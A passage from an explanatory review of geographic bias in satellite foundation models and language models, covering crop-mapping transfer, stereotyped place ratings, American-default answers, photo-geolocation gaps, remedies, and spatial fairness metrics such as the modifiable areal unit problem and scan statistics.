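Their figures support it for only one of the two satellite models they tested. On fMoW, the specialised models scored between 432 and 437. On a version of the dataset that uses Sentinel-2 images, fine-tuned SatMAE scored 16, but fine-tuned CROMA scored 448. The comparison is also loose, because the images differ and the team measured clustering within a radius of about 320 kilometres for the specialised models and 64 kilometres for the pretrained ones.

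The comparison between CROMA and SatMAE is fairer because both faced the same test images. WorldStrat, a global collection of satellite images, appears twice with different sets of labels:

| | CROMA accuracy | SatMAE accuracy | CROMA bias score | SatMAE bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMoW | 53% | 65% | 448 | 16 |
| WorldStrat, first labels | 61% | 52% | 276 | 6 |
| WorldStrat, second labels | 70% | 67% | 252 | 19 |
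| EuroSAT | 97% | 74% | 97 | 13 |

CROMA was more accurate than SatMAE on three of the four tests but far more biased on all four. The exception was fMoW, where SatMAE may have had an advantage because its developers had pretrained it on that dataset. Fine-tuning the encoder instead of keeping it frozen lowered the bias score in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset and raised it in the other four.

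Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that CROMA's design makes it better at picking up geographic patterns in the images, so that it overfits to them. The pretraining data are another possible cause, but neither model had an even sample, since fMoW leans towards cities and the Global North. A model can also score low because it fails nearly everywhere. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 64, far below CROMA, but got only 6% of the fMoW images right.

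### Gaps between ecological regions

To form their six ecological groups, Hossain and colleagues first assigned each test image to one of 14 biomes, which are large regions with similar climate and vegetation, according to where the centre of the image fell. Many biomes had too few images to score separately, so the team merged them as follows. The numbers are test images:

| Group | Biomes included | EuroSAT | BigEarthNet | South African crops | MMEarth20K |
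|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense forest | Tropical moist, tropical conifer and temperate conifer forest | 25 | 14 | – | 569 |
| Seasonal forest | Tropical dry, temperate broadleaf and boreal forest | 724 | 535 | – | 503 |
| Grassland and scrub | Savanna, temperate grassland, Mediterranean scrub | 239 | 336 | 875 | 342 |
| Cold land | Mountain grassland, tundra | – | – | – | 290 |
| Desert | Desert and dry scrub | – | – | 124 | 183 |
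| Wetland | Flooded grassland, mangrove | – | – | – | 113 |

The groups reflect how land looks from above and how it changes over the year. They mix rich and poor countries. For example, a savanna in Mali and a hillside in Portugal belong to the same group.

Prithvi-EO-2.0's drop of about seven points in its worst group on EuroSAT is the least certain of the measured gaps, because that group, dense forest, had only 25 images. If a model gets 21 of 25 images right, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. SatMAE's score on the same images rose from 74% to 95% when the team changed only how they trained the output layer.

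The gap on BigEarthNet rests on more evidence. Its worst group, grassland and scrub, had 336 images, and all three models scored 9 to 14 points lower on it than on seasonal forest. The other two models' results also support Prithvi's low score on South African desert crops, since both scored at least six points lower in the desert than in the country's grassland and scrub.

MMEarth20K is the best of the four tests because it covers every group with at least 113 images. Its results also reveal a problem with comparing the worst group to the overall score. Prithvi scored 48.0% overall, which is higher than its score in any of the six groups. The score is an average over land-cover classes, and a class that covers little of a group's land tends to score badly there. Splitting the test set therefore lowers the scores by itself. Comparing one group with another avoids most of this problem:

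| | Best group | Desert | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | 44.5% | 35.3% | 37.3% |
| SatMAE | 40.9% | 34.1% | 30.8% |
| DOFA | 37.8% | 32.5% | 27.6% |

Desert and wetland were the two worst groups for all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They also had the fewest training images, 1,381 and 964 out of 16,000. The gap could come from the pretraining, the shortage of labels, or land that is harder to classify. Hossain and colleagues found that giving weak groups more weight while training the output layer raised Prithvi's desert score to 40.3%, with the encoder still frozen, so at least part of its desert gap probably didn't come from the encoder. The labels could also contribute, since they come from Dynamic World, a land-cover map produced by a model. If that map is less accurate in wetlands, correct predictions there will more often count as mistakes.

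Hossain and colleagues did not include a model without pretraining, so their results show that gaps remain after pretraining but not whether pretraining narrowed or widened them. Testing this would require training an otherwise identical model from random weights on the same labels, then comparing the two models' scores for each group on the same test images. The study also kept its encoders frozen, and fine-tuning them might have closed some of the gaps.

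### Moving a model to another continent

*Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026) found that, on American farms, AlphaEarth's embeddings were competitive with purpose-built models for predicting crop yields and for mapping tillage by county, provided that the training data were local. Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, also tested the embeddings in India. They trained classifiers to recognise maize, rice and wheat from the embeddings and, separately, from simpler measures of the light each field reflects. They scored the classifiers by F1 averaged over the three crops, where 1 is perfect.

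With training and test fields from the same country, the embeddings scored 0.98 in the United States and 0.83 in India. Plain reflectance, the average brightness of a field in six colour and infrared bands, scored 0.85 and 0.87. The United States thus had a clear lead with the pretrained embeddings but not with reflectance. Part of that lead is an artefact of where the crops grow. Nearly all the American rice fields were in one county and nearly all the wheat in another, and a classifier given only the county scored 0.71.

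The embeddings also suited the Indian fields badly. The team averaged them over squares 160 metres wide, about 17 times the area of the median Indian field, so most of each square belonged to other fields. A finer average might have worked better, but the calendar period is harder for a user to change. AlphaEarth summarises each calendar year separately, while Indian farmers sowed this wheat in late 2020 and harvested it by April 2021. The 2021 embedding covers only the second half of the season and the months after harvest. Any map built from these annual embeddings inherits that mismatch, much as Mai and colleagues warned, although Goyal and colleagues did not test how much it reduces accuracy.

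Classifiers did far worse when trained in one country and applied in the other. One trained on American embeddings scored 0.16 in India, and one trained on Indian embeddings scored 0.22 in the United States. In a typical run, the American classifier labelled 96% of the Indian fields as maize, though most of them grew wheat. Classifiers based on a simple index of field greenness over time scored 0.47 and 0.57. The embeddings' scores varied with the type of classifier but stayed below those of the greenness index for all four types tested.

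The embeddings still held useful information about the new country. Training on just 50 local fields per crop, without the foreign data, raised the scores to 0.64 in India and 0.97 in the United States. Adding the foreign data to those local fields lowered the scores to 0.50 and 0.92.

One plausible reason for the failures is that embeddings record where a place is as well as what grows there. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) reports an attempt to predict the coordinates of 284 farms, most of them in Spain, from embeddings. When all British farms were held out of training, predictions from AlphaEarth were off by 157 to 189 kilometres. When Spanish farms were held out, the errors were 232 to 633 kilometres with AlphaEarth and 705 to 1,177 with ordinary Sentinel-2 data. An output layer can therefore learn to associate a certain kind of landscape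 with maize, which works in Illinois but not in Uttar Pradesh.

Tests within Africa are little more encouraging. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* used 6,404 maize yields from five countries, holding out one country at a time. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) review tests of this kind in sub-Saharan Africa and Argentina and conclude that frozen embeddings offered no advantage over simple measures of reflected light.

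Kolluru and colleagues tested what happens when users download an adapted model and apply it unchanged, as many do. They took a crop-mapping version of Prithvi-EO-2.0 that its developers had adapted with about 5,000 US samples, and ran it on 37 areas in 12 countries. Its average accuracy was 65% in the United States and 40% in Europe, with South America and Canada in between and South America ahead of Canada. Accuracy therefore didn't follow wealth, although the South American areas may have contained more forest, which is easier to label than crops. The team also had to use a different reference map for each region, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

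The timing of the images explained much of the drop. The model takes three images from different dates in the growing season. When the researchers kept the location the same but moved the dates out of step with the local season, accuracy fell sharply. This is more hopeful than if the model had failed to recognise foreign fields, because users can choose better dates without new labels.

However, a user who chooses the wrong dates may not notice, because the model's reported confidence stayed high as its accuracy fell. In each affected area, it gave 12% to 51% of the land confident labels that were almost all wrong. Running the model many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers varied gave a better warning. The answers varied more with badly timed images than with well-timed ones in all eight areas where the researchers compared the two.

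## How do language models misjudge places?

Language models learn about places mostly from text, unlike satellite models, which learn from pictures. They rank places fairly well on measurable facts such as population density, though they make more mistakes about poorer countries. When a prompt asks for a judgement that has no true answer, such as where people are more intelligent, several models have favoured richer places. Many models also give American answers to questions that don't mention a country. They tend to locate photographs more accurately when the photographs were taken in rich or populous cities.

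### How a model learns about places from text

A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If "beautiful skyline" appears ten times as often near one city's name as near another's, the model will tend to rank the first city as more beautiful. *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) gives this example and adds a second cause, a shortage of text about some places. English made up 93% of the training data for earlier GPT models, so those models saw less text about places that people describe mainly in other languages.

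Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which discourages some kinds of reply. Kerche and colleagues suspect that this is why ChatGPT avoided choosing most often when they asked which country's people were lazier or uglier, and least often when they asked about safety or political stability. Even when this training discourages an answer, the model may keep the association behind it.

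Models that accept images also learn from captioned pictures. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined the captions in three widely used collections and found large differences in how well they represent different regions of the world.

A model can get facts about a place wrong, such as a district's infant mortality, and researchers can check these against statistics. It can also make stereotyped judgements, which show up only as a pattern across many answers.

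### Rating places by their coordinates

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, tested both kinds of error on five models from 2023: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B. Each prompt gave a location's coordinates, address and a list of nearby places, and asked for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to all other inhabited places on Earth. The researchers mapped the ratings for 2,000 locations around the world.

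They compared the ratings with official data using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = Cov(R(x), R(y)) ÷ (σ(R(x)) × σ(R(y)))

Here x is the model's ratings, y is the true values, and R replaces each number with its position in the ranking. Cov, the covariance, measures how closely the two rankings rise and fall together, and σ is the standard deviation of each ranking. For infant mortality, ρ ranged from 0.68 for Llama 2 to 0.83 for GPT-4 Turbo. For population density, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.76.

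The remaining errors followed a geographic pattern. The models ranked places in Africa and India too low for population density, and places in South and South-East Asia too low for infant mortality. They ranked poorer regions too high for their share of built-up land. Manvi and colleagues call these errors systemic but not severe. They note that the models could state these areas' populations when asked for the numbers, so the rating format may explain part of the error.

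Kerche and colleagues describe two other studies of factual answers. In their WorldBench project, Moayeri and colleagues (2024) found that language models were less accurate on questions about poorer countries, especially those in sub-Saharan Africa. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT about environmental justice in every American county and were less likely to get detailed answers about rural and lower-income counties.

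For stereotyped judgement, Manvi and colleagues asked the models to rate residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. They argued that an unbiased model would rate every place the same, rate places at random or refuse. They then calculated how closely the ratings followed infant survival, which they used as a stand-in for living conditions. The bias score combines this with two other quantities:

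bias score = ρ × MAD × a²

MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of prompts that the model answers. If a model answers every prompt, its ρ is 0.6 and its MAD is one point, then its score is 0.6. If it refused half of the prompts and nothing else changed, its score would fall to 0.15.

| | ρ for attractiveness | ρ for intelligence | ρ for morality | Average bias score |
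|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Every model gave higher ratings on all five traits to residents of places with better infant survival, though the link was weak for some models. The low ratings were mainly for Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia. The researchers also asked the models about things that hardly vary between places, such as residents' body temperature. The models showed little agreement on these, so the prompt format alone probably didn't produce the pattern in the trait ratings.

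A model can have a low bias score and still consistently prefer some places. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.01 for intelligence, because its ratings hardly varied or it often refused. Manvi and colleagues then calculated an average rating from the probabilities that the model gave to each possible first digit, instead of taking only its most likely rating. This raised the model's ρ for intelligence from 0.22 to 0.59. Some differences between places were tiny fractions of a point, which a user would never notice in a rating, but they could decide the answer if the user made the model choose between two places.

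### Making a model choose

Between March and May 2025, Kerche and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the makers of ChatGPT, questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" and told it to reply with one name only. They asked about every pair of countries in both orders. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other both times. With 197 countries, each question took 38,612 queries, and the whole project took 20.3 million.

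When asked where people are smarter, the model put all the high-income countries in the top group. It gave most African countries the lowest ranking and placed Chad last. It ranked France first for artsy people and for bread.

A forced choice can create a preference that an open question would not show. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT in its ordinary interface for the best country in the world, it listed several criteria and named countries for each without picking a winner. All the countries were high-income and most were Western, so the answer still favoured rich places, but much less strongly. A model that gives its most likely answer will make the same forced choice whether its preference is slight or strong.

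GPT-4o-mini's choices also don't form a consistent ranking, because it sometimes chose country A over B, B over C, and C over A. A country's exact rank therefore means little. The broad regional pattern is more informative, since random choices would not have put every high-income country in the top group.

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ten models using 100 forced-choice prompts, which its researchers wrote so that neither option had an advantage. One prompt described two job candidates, one from India and one from the UK, and asked in a single word whom to interview. The researchers put each prompt to each model once, between July and September 2024, and calculated

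score = 10 × (prompts − answers that decline to choose) ÷ prompts.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 4.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.5 |

The paper calls this a measure of regional bias, but it counts only how often a model names a region, not which one, so it is better read as a measure of caution. A model that chose the Indian candidate half the time and the British one the other half would score 10, the same as a model that always chose the British one. Caution is useful, since a model that declines to choose can't favour anyone, but a high score doesn't show whom a model favours. The prompts also push models towards choosing by demanding a single word. The gap between 95 choices for GPT-3.5 and 25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet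 is too wide to be chance, but the four lowest scores are too close to rank those models reliably.

### Open questions that don't name a country

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", and let them answer freely. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages. The questions named no country, so the language was the only clue to where the user might be. The team collected correct answers for 49 places where people speak those languages.

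Their measure of American bias is the share of a model's answers that include the American answer, minus the share expected by coincidence. Local and American answers sometimes match. The legal drinking age, for example, is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. Across the 11 languages other than English, the American answer was correct locally 26% of the time, but the models gave it 50% of the time. The difference ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

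Some of these American answers do little harm. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one, as when a Korean question about dialling codes produced the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date for the American constitution. In another 8.7%, the model favoured an answer that the United States shares with only some of the countries where people speak the language. Among Spanish-speaking countries, for instance, 911 is the emergency number in Mexico but not in Spain.

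The models also favoured some countries over others with the same language. Spanish answers over-represented Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua. French answers over-represented France at the expense of Haiti, Congo and Mali. The number of speakers, on a logarithmic scale, explained 41% of the variation between places. If language is the only clue, guessing a populous country is a sensible way to be right for the most users, but it disadvantages people in small countries, much as training on average error can disadvantage villages.

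### When the prompt mentions the user's location

Companies can avoid some of this guessing by telling the model where the user is. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the location is irrelevant. They gave five models 100 requests that had nothing to do with place, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and repeated them for users in each of 193 countries. They put the country in a short profile before the user's message, in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model), or in both. The table shows how often the answer mentioned the user's country:

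| | In the message | In the system prompt | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

Without a location, the rate was at most 0.04%. The highest rate, 31.7%, is a better guide to what users would see than its ratio to this baseline. Col and Chan stress that ratio, 793, but it is so large mainly because the baseline is only eight answers in 19,300.

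They also replaced the country with the word "Unknown" and found that, for Llama 3.1-8B, leakage (their term for these mentions) was still 12 to 72 times the baseline. They conclude that the profile's format affects the answer even without a real location. The evidence is weaker than the ratios suggest, because they counted answers containing the word "Unknown", which can appear in an ordinary story. Still, some answers treated it as a place, with phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown".

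This effect doesn't clearly favour rich countries. The rates had no significant link with GDP per person or internet use, and were only slightly lower in countries where more people go on to higher education. Differences between countries are also uncertain because the software looked for the country's name, so it would miss a story set in Bishkek for a user in Kyrgyzstan if the story didn't name Kyrgyzstan. Not every mention is a mistake, since many users like local references, and Col and Chan did not measure whether the answers got worse.

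When users ask where to go, language models' recommendations seem to skew towards affluent areas. Col and Chan cite Dudy and colleagues (2025), who found this bias.

A location can also mislead a model when it is relevant but imprecise. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five models where a photograph was taken and added a true but rough hint, such as "I took this photo near" a landmark. The landmark was between half a kilometre and six kilometres away. When the photograph showed few usable clues, the models repeated the hint, so their typical error equalled the distance to the landmark.

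### Where was this photograph taken?

Guessing the location of a photograph has a true answer, so it tests knowledge of places directly. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, showed four models images from Google Street View. Part of the test covered 60 large cities in 43 countries. It counted a city as developed if it was among the 50 with the most millionaires, and as populous if it had more than ten million people. The table gives the share of answers that named the right city:

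| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed cities | 72.8% | 62.5% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| Developing cities | 64.3% | 61.7% | 33.2% | 7.7% |
| Populous cities | 76.2% | 68.6% | 45.6% | 19.3% |
| Less populous cities | 61.1% | 57.5% | 28.5% | 6.9% |

All four models did better in developed cities, by an average of seven points, though Gemini's gap was less than one point. The average gap by population was larger, at 14 points. Many rich cities are also populous, so population may explain part of the models' advantage in developed cities.

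The models often defaulted to a country's best-known city. In another part of the test, Lagos made up a tenth of the Nigerian images, but GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 43.7% of the time and never named Nnewi or Uyo.

In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. They report that average distance errors differed by 50% to 103% between developed and developing regions. Image quality doesn't explain the gap, because the images from developing regions were just as sharp and slightly newer.

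Their detailed results are less uniform. When the models saw four fixed views of each place, all six made larger errors in developing regions, by 452 to 1,936 kilometres, and the gap clearly exceeded the margin of error for five. When the models could also move along the street and look around, the gap was clear for only two, GPT-5 Mini and Geo-R1, and Geo-R1 rarely managed to use the controls. Llama 4 Scout did better in developing regions, though that difference could be chance. More views of a place may therefore help most where a model is least accurate, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

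Other tests also found that models do better in the West. *From Pixels to Places* found higher accuracy in North America, Western Europe and Australia. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found consistently smaller errors in Europe on photographs of landmarks. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models scored 42.7% higher on images from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, than on images from the Chinese site Bilibili. This last gap is harder to interpret because the two sets of images may not have been equally difficult.

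Models also use the people in a photograph as clues. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to add a person to the foreground of 329 photographs from around the world, varying the person's apparent race, gender and clothing. All seven models then placed fewer photographs within 2,500 kilometres of their true locations, with relative drops of 16% to 47%. For GeoCLIP, a model built to locate photographs, the share fell from 81.9% to 55.3%.

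Part of that drop occurs because a person hides some of the scene. To measure this, the team covered the same patch in the original and edited photographs. They attribute 8.5 of GeoCLIP's 26.6 lost points to the hidden scenery and 0.7 to changes in the background, which leaves about 17 points for the person's face, body and clothes. Clothing that the team associated with the person's race increased the drop for most groups, including by another 15.5 points for a Black person.

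The wrong guesses often moved towards the region that the team associated with the added person's race. This happened in 16% to 24% of possible cases for the general-purpose models and in more than 28% for the three specialised ones. These rates somewhat overstate the effect of race, since any change to a photograph would move some guesses into that region by chance.

### Newer models

Newer models have superseded those that Manvi and colleagues tested in 2024 and the ten tested in *Regional Bias in Large Language Models*. None of the later studies repeated the coordinate ratings on newer models, so it is unclear whether those models still rate the residents of poor countries as less intelligent or less moral.

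On other measures, greater ability hasn't reliably removed the bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Among the open models they compared by size, the larger ones had more American bias. Col and Chan's June 2026 test of user locations included Claude Sonnet 4.6. So conclusions about the strongest models of late 2026 rest largely on tests of older models.

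### Remedies and their measured effect

The simplest remedy is to name the country in the prompt. When Mor-Lan and colleagues did this, more accurate models had a larger share of American answers among their remaining errors. They take this as evidence that the bias persists as models improve, but the number of wrong American answers could still fall. For example, if one model makes 30 errors, six of them American answers, and a better one makes ten, three of them American answers, the share rises from 20% to 30% while the number halves.

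Zhang and Wang warned models that the user's hint might be inaccurate and told them to rely on the image. The models followed the instruction, but their answers improved only when the image contained enough clues to replace the hint.

Giving models access to web search has had mixed results. Qian and colleagues found that it raised scores by an average of 6.5% in relative terms when models had to place photographs precisely, often to the street. It didn't reliably help them name the country, a task on which GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13.2%. These averages don't show whether search narrowed the gap between regions. Search can also add an imbalance of its own, as *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models draw on less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

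Niccoli and colleagues blurred the faces of the people they had added to photographs. This recovered 1.7 to 11.7 percentage points of GeoCLIP's accuracy, depending on the person's apparent race. Most of the drop remained because clothing and other cues were still visible.

Further training can reduce one bias while increasing another. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models treated countries that share a language more evenly but gave more American answers. They tended to list several answers where the untuned models gave one, and the added answers often included the American one.

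Col and Chan tried to train two models to ignore irrelevant locations by pairing the same neutral answer with many different countries. The share of answers that mentioned the user's country went from 13.74% to 13.56% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 12.80% to 12.88% for Qwen3-8B, and neither change is distinguishable from chance. Col and Chan conclude that the tendency comes from pretraining and that light retraining can't remove it. That goes further than their evidence, since they tried only one light method, which adjusts a small set of added weights. Other training data or a fuller retraining might work better.

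## How is geographic bias measured, and when can the measurement be trusted?

A model can look biased or unbiased depending on where a researcher draws the boundaries between regions. Several methods reduce this dependence, but someone still has to decide which differences between places count as unfair. The test data are often a bigger problem, because they tend to be sparse or missing where people most suspect bias.

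### Comparing groups of places

The simplest method is to sort the test points into groups and score the model on each. Researchers then report the worst-group score or the range, which is the difference between the best and worst group scores. The range leaves out every group in between.

For yes-or-no predictions, a researcher can compare how often a model misses real cases and how often it raises false alarms in each group. Equality of opportunity, the standard used in the audit of building datasets in Tanzania and the Philippines, requires only that the rate of missed cases be the same in every group. Equalised odds also requires the same rate of false alarms. A slum detector that finds 80% of the slums in each of two cities, but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary blocks in one and 20% in the other, satisfies equality of opportunity but not equalised odds.

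These comparisons work well when the groups exist independently of the study, as countries do. Often the researcher has to invent the groups. Suppose a land-cover model is right 90%, 50%, 50% and 90% of the time in four adjacent strips of equal size, from left to right. The result depends on how the researcher divides them:

| Regions | Accuracy in each | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Left half, right half | 70%, 70% | 0 points |
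| Outer strips, middle strips | 90%, 50% | 40 points |
| Three equal regions, left to right | 80%, 50%, 80% | 30 points |
| Four strips | 90%, 50%, 50%, 90% | 40 points |

Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) trace its discovery to 1934 and its name to 1979 in *Position*, the revised version of their *Spatial Fairness*. They distinguish a zonal effect, where results change because the boundaries move, from a scale effect, where results change because the regions get larger or smaller. Comparing halves with outer and middle strips shows the zonal effect, and comparing halves with quarters shows the scale effect. A developer who wanted this model to look fair could report only the results for the two halves, and every number would be correct.

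### Averaging over many sets of boundaries

In *Fairness by “Where”*, Xie, He and colleagues (2022) proposed using many sets of boundaries instead of one. They divide the area into grids with different numbers of rows and columns and score the model in every cell. For each grid, they calculate the average distance of the cell scores from their mean, then average the results over all the grids. With the four strips, the average distance is 0 points for two columns, 13.3 for three and 20 for four. The combined score is 11.1, which shows a disparity that the two-column grid misses.

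The researcher still chooses which grids to include and how to weight them. Leaving out the four-column grid would lower the score to 6.7.

A more serious weakness appears when the test points are unevenly spread. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (2023), Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues built two sets of 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes. The fair set used the locations of mortgage applicants in Florida and gave each one a 50% chance of a positive outcome. The unfair set had points scattered evenly over a rectangle, with twice as many positives in the left half as in the right. They measured unfairness as the variance between grid cells, averaged over 100 grids. The fair set scored 0.0522 and the unfair set 0.0431, so the method rated the fair set as less fair.

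Chance explains the reversal. If a cell contains n outcomes and each is positive with probability p, chance alone gives the cell's share of positives a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ n. The grids had 10 to 40 rows and columns, so a typical cell in the unfair set held about 16 outcomes. Chance contributes roughly 0.014 to the unfair set's score and the real difference between the halves about 0.028, which together nearly account for the 0.0431. The fair set has no real difference, so its whole score of 0.0522 comes from chance, and is about what cells with five outcomes each would produce.

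Xie and colleagues tested their score on a crop map of part of California's Central Valley, where every pixel had a label and no cell was sparse. Most geographic test sets are more like the Florida one, with few labels in some cells.

### Searching for regions that stand out

Sacharidis and colleagues offer a test that takes the number of points into account. It borrows from methods for detecting disease outbreaks. For each candidate region, the test calculates

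ratio = likelihood of the data with separate rates inside and outside ÷ likelihood with one rate everywhere.

A large ratio means that chance would not easily explain the difference between the region and its surroundings, given the region's number of points. If each of the four strips has 100 test points, the logarithm of the ratio is about 15 for the leftmost strip and 41 for the two middle strips together, so the search would select the middle two.

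Searching thousands of regions will always turn up something odd. To allow for this, the researchers keep every point where it is and assign new outcomes at random, using the overall rate. They repeat the whole search on this simulated map and record its largest ratio. After 999 simulations, if the real map's largest ratio ranks third among all 1,000, the p-value is 0.003. A low p-value is evidence that outcomes depend on location. (One sentence in the paper states this rule backwards, but the abstract and the results apply it correctly.)

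The researchers tried the test on 206,418 mortgage applications to Bank of America from 2021, of which 62% succeeded. On a grid of 100 by 50 cells, 59 cells differed significantly from the rest. The strongest difference was in northern California, where 84% of nearly 8,000 applications succeeded. The averaging method instead pointed to cells such as one in Iowa where all five applications were refused. At the national refusal rate of 38%, five applications would all be refused about once in 125 times, which is unremarkable on a map with thousands of cells.

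The same test can check for performance gaps. For Los Angeles, the team trained a model to predict whether a reported crime was serious. The model recognised 58% of serious crimes overall, but only 51% of the almost 3,000 serious crimes in a cell covering Hollywood. This was one of five cells that differed significantly.

A significant result doesn't prove that a region is treated unfairly. Applicants in northern California, for example, may have had higher incomes, and the researchers present such regions as places to investigate further. With enough test points, the search will also flag differences too small to matter. The simulated maps also treat every outcome as independent, although neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. Real errors therefore cluster more than simulated ones even without bias, so the test probably flags too many regions.

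### Comparing a map of errors with a reference pattern

Wang and colleagues' GeoBS framework treats bias as the distance between two maps. One shows where a model succeeded and failed, and the other is a reference pattern that represents an unbiased model. The researcher must choose the reference pattern and how to measure the distance.

Wang and colleagues reported scores for the successes and failures of CROMA and SatMAE. These scores measure how surprising the arrangement of good and bad results among the test points would be if it had come from a random shuffle. They rise when failures are next to other failures.

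Their three newer scores use relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. The method takes a circular region, divides it into patches and calculates for each patch

relative entropy = Σ (share in region) × log(share in region ÷ share in patch),

where the sum runs over the possible results, here "right" and "wrong". The value is zero when the patch has the same proportions as the region. The score for the region is the average over its patches, weighted by their numbers of points.

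In the example, the whole area is 70% right and 30% wrong. For a strip that is 90% right, the relative entropy is 0.7 × log(0.7 ÷ 0.9) + 0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ 0.1), which is 0.154 with natural logarithms. For a strip that is 50% right, it is 0.082. The average over the four strips is 0.118.

The three scores differ only in the shape of the patches:

- The grid version uses equal squares, and finds the scale at which errors concentrate.
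- The distance version uses rings around a centre, so it can detect a model that gets worse away from a city.
- The direction version uses sectors, like slices of a cake, and detects a model that does better on one side than on the other.

Rings centred on the middle of the four strips would show the drop in accuracy there. Two sectors, one facing left and one facing right, would each have 70% accuracy and give a score of zero. The modifiable areal unit problem therefore remains, but the researcher has to state which kind of pattern the score is meant to detect. Wang and colleagues criticise the averaging method for mixing these patterns in one number.

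The choice of score can decide which of two models looks more biased. On EuroSAT, the averaging method gives CROMA 8.7 and SatMAE 15.7, so CROMA looks fairer. For the same predictions, the score based on random shuffles made CROMA look far worse.

Two features of the relative-entropy scores also limit what they can detect. First, they compare each patch with the region around it, which had a radius of about 64 to 1,300 kilometres in the tests, and not with the rest of the world. If a model were equally poor across a large country, most regions inside that country would look uniform and score close to zero. Second, Wang and colleagues left out regions where the model was right everywhere or wrong everywhere, because the calculation could otherwise give infinite values. The scores therefore omit regions where the model always fails, which an auditor would want to find.

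Second, small patches score above zero by chance. Even if the model is unbiased, a patch with ten points adds about 0.05 on average, two-fifths of the score in the example. Wang and colleagues chose settings that put at least 100 points in each region and more than ten in at least two of its patches. These minimums keep the score computable but are too low to make the effect of chance negligible.

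### Doing without boundaries

B-Fair, the method of Jafta and colleagues, is for decisions about people, such as loans or insurance, and has no regions at all. It estimates a smooth surface π that gives, for every location, the probability that a resident belongs to a protected group. It then compares people who are alike in the features that should matter for the decision, after removing the part of those features that location explains. The score is

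T = Σ wᵢⱼ × |πᵢ − πⱼ| × dᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼ,

summed over pairs of people. The weight w is close to 1 for people who are very similar. The last factor, d, is the difference between their outcomes if the person in the area with more protected residents did worse, and zero otherwise. Two identical drivers in areas with π of 0.8 and 0.3, whose premiums differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, add 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the first driver pays more.

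Because π is an estimate, the method draws hundreds of plausible versions of the surface and recalculates T for each, which gives a range of values.

Jafta and colleagues applied this to the car-insurance premiums that ProPublica had investigated, using only the Chicago data. With a single best estimate of the surface, T was 0.0037, just under the threshold of 0.00372, so the test was inconclusive. Across 500 versions of the surface, T averaged 0.0040, with a 95% interval of 0.0039 to 0.0041, entirely above the threshold. The implied gap was $59 per policy, compared with $32 from the single estimate.

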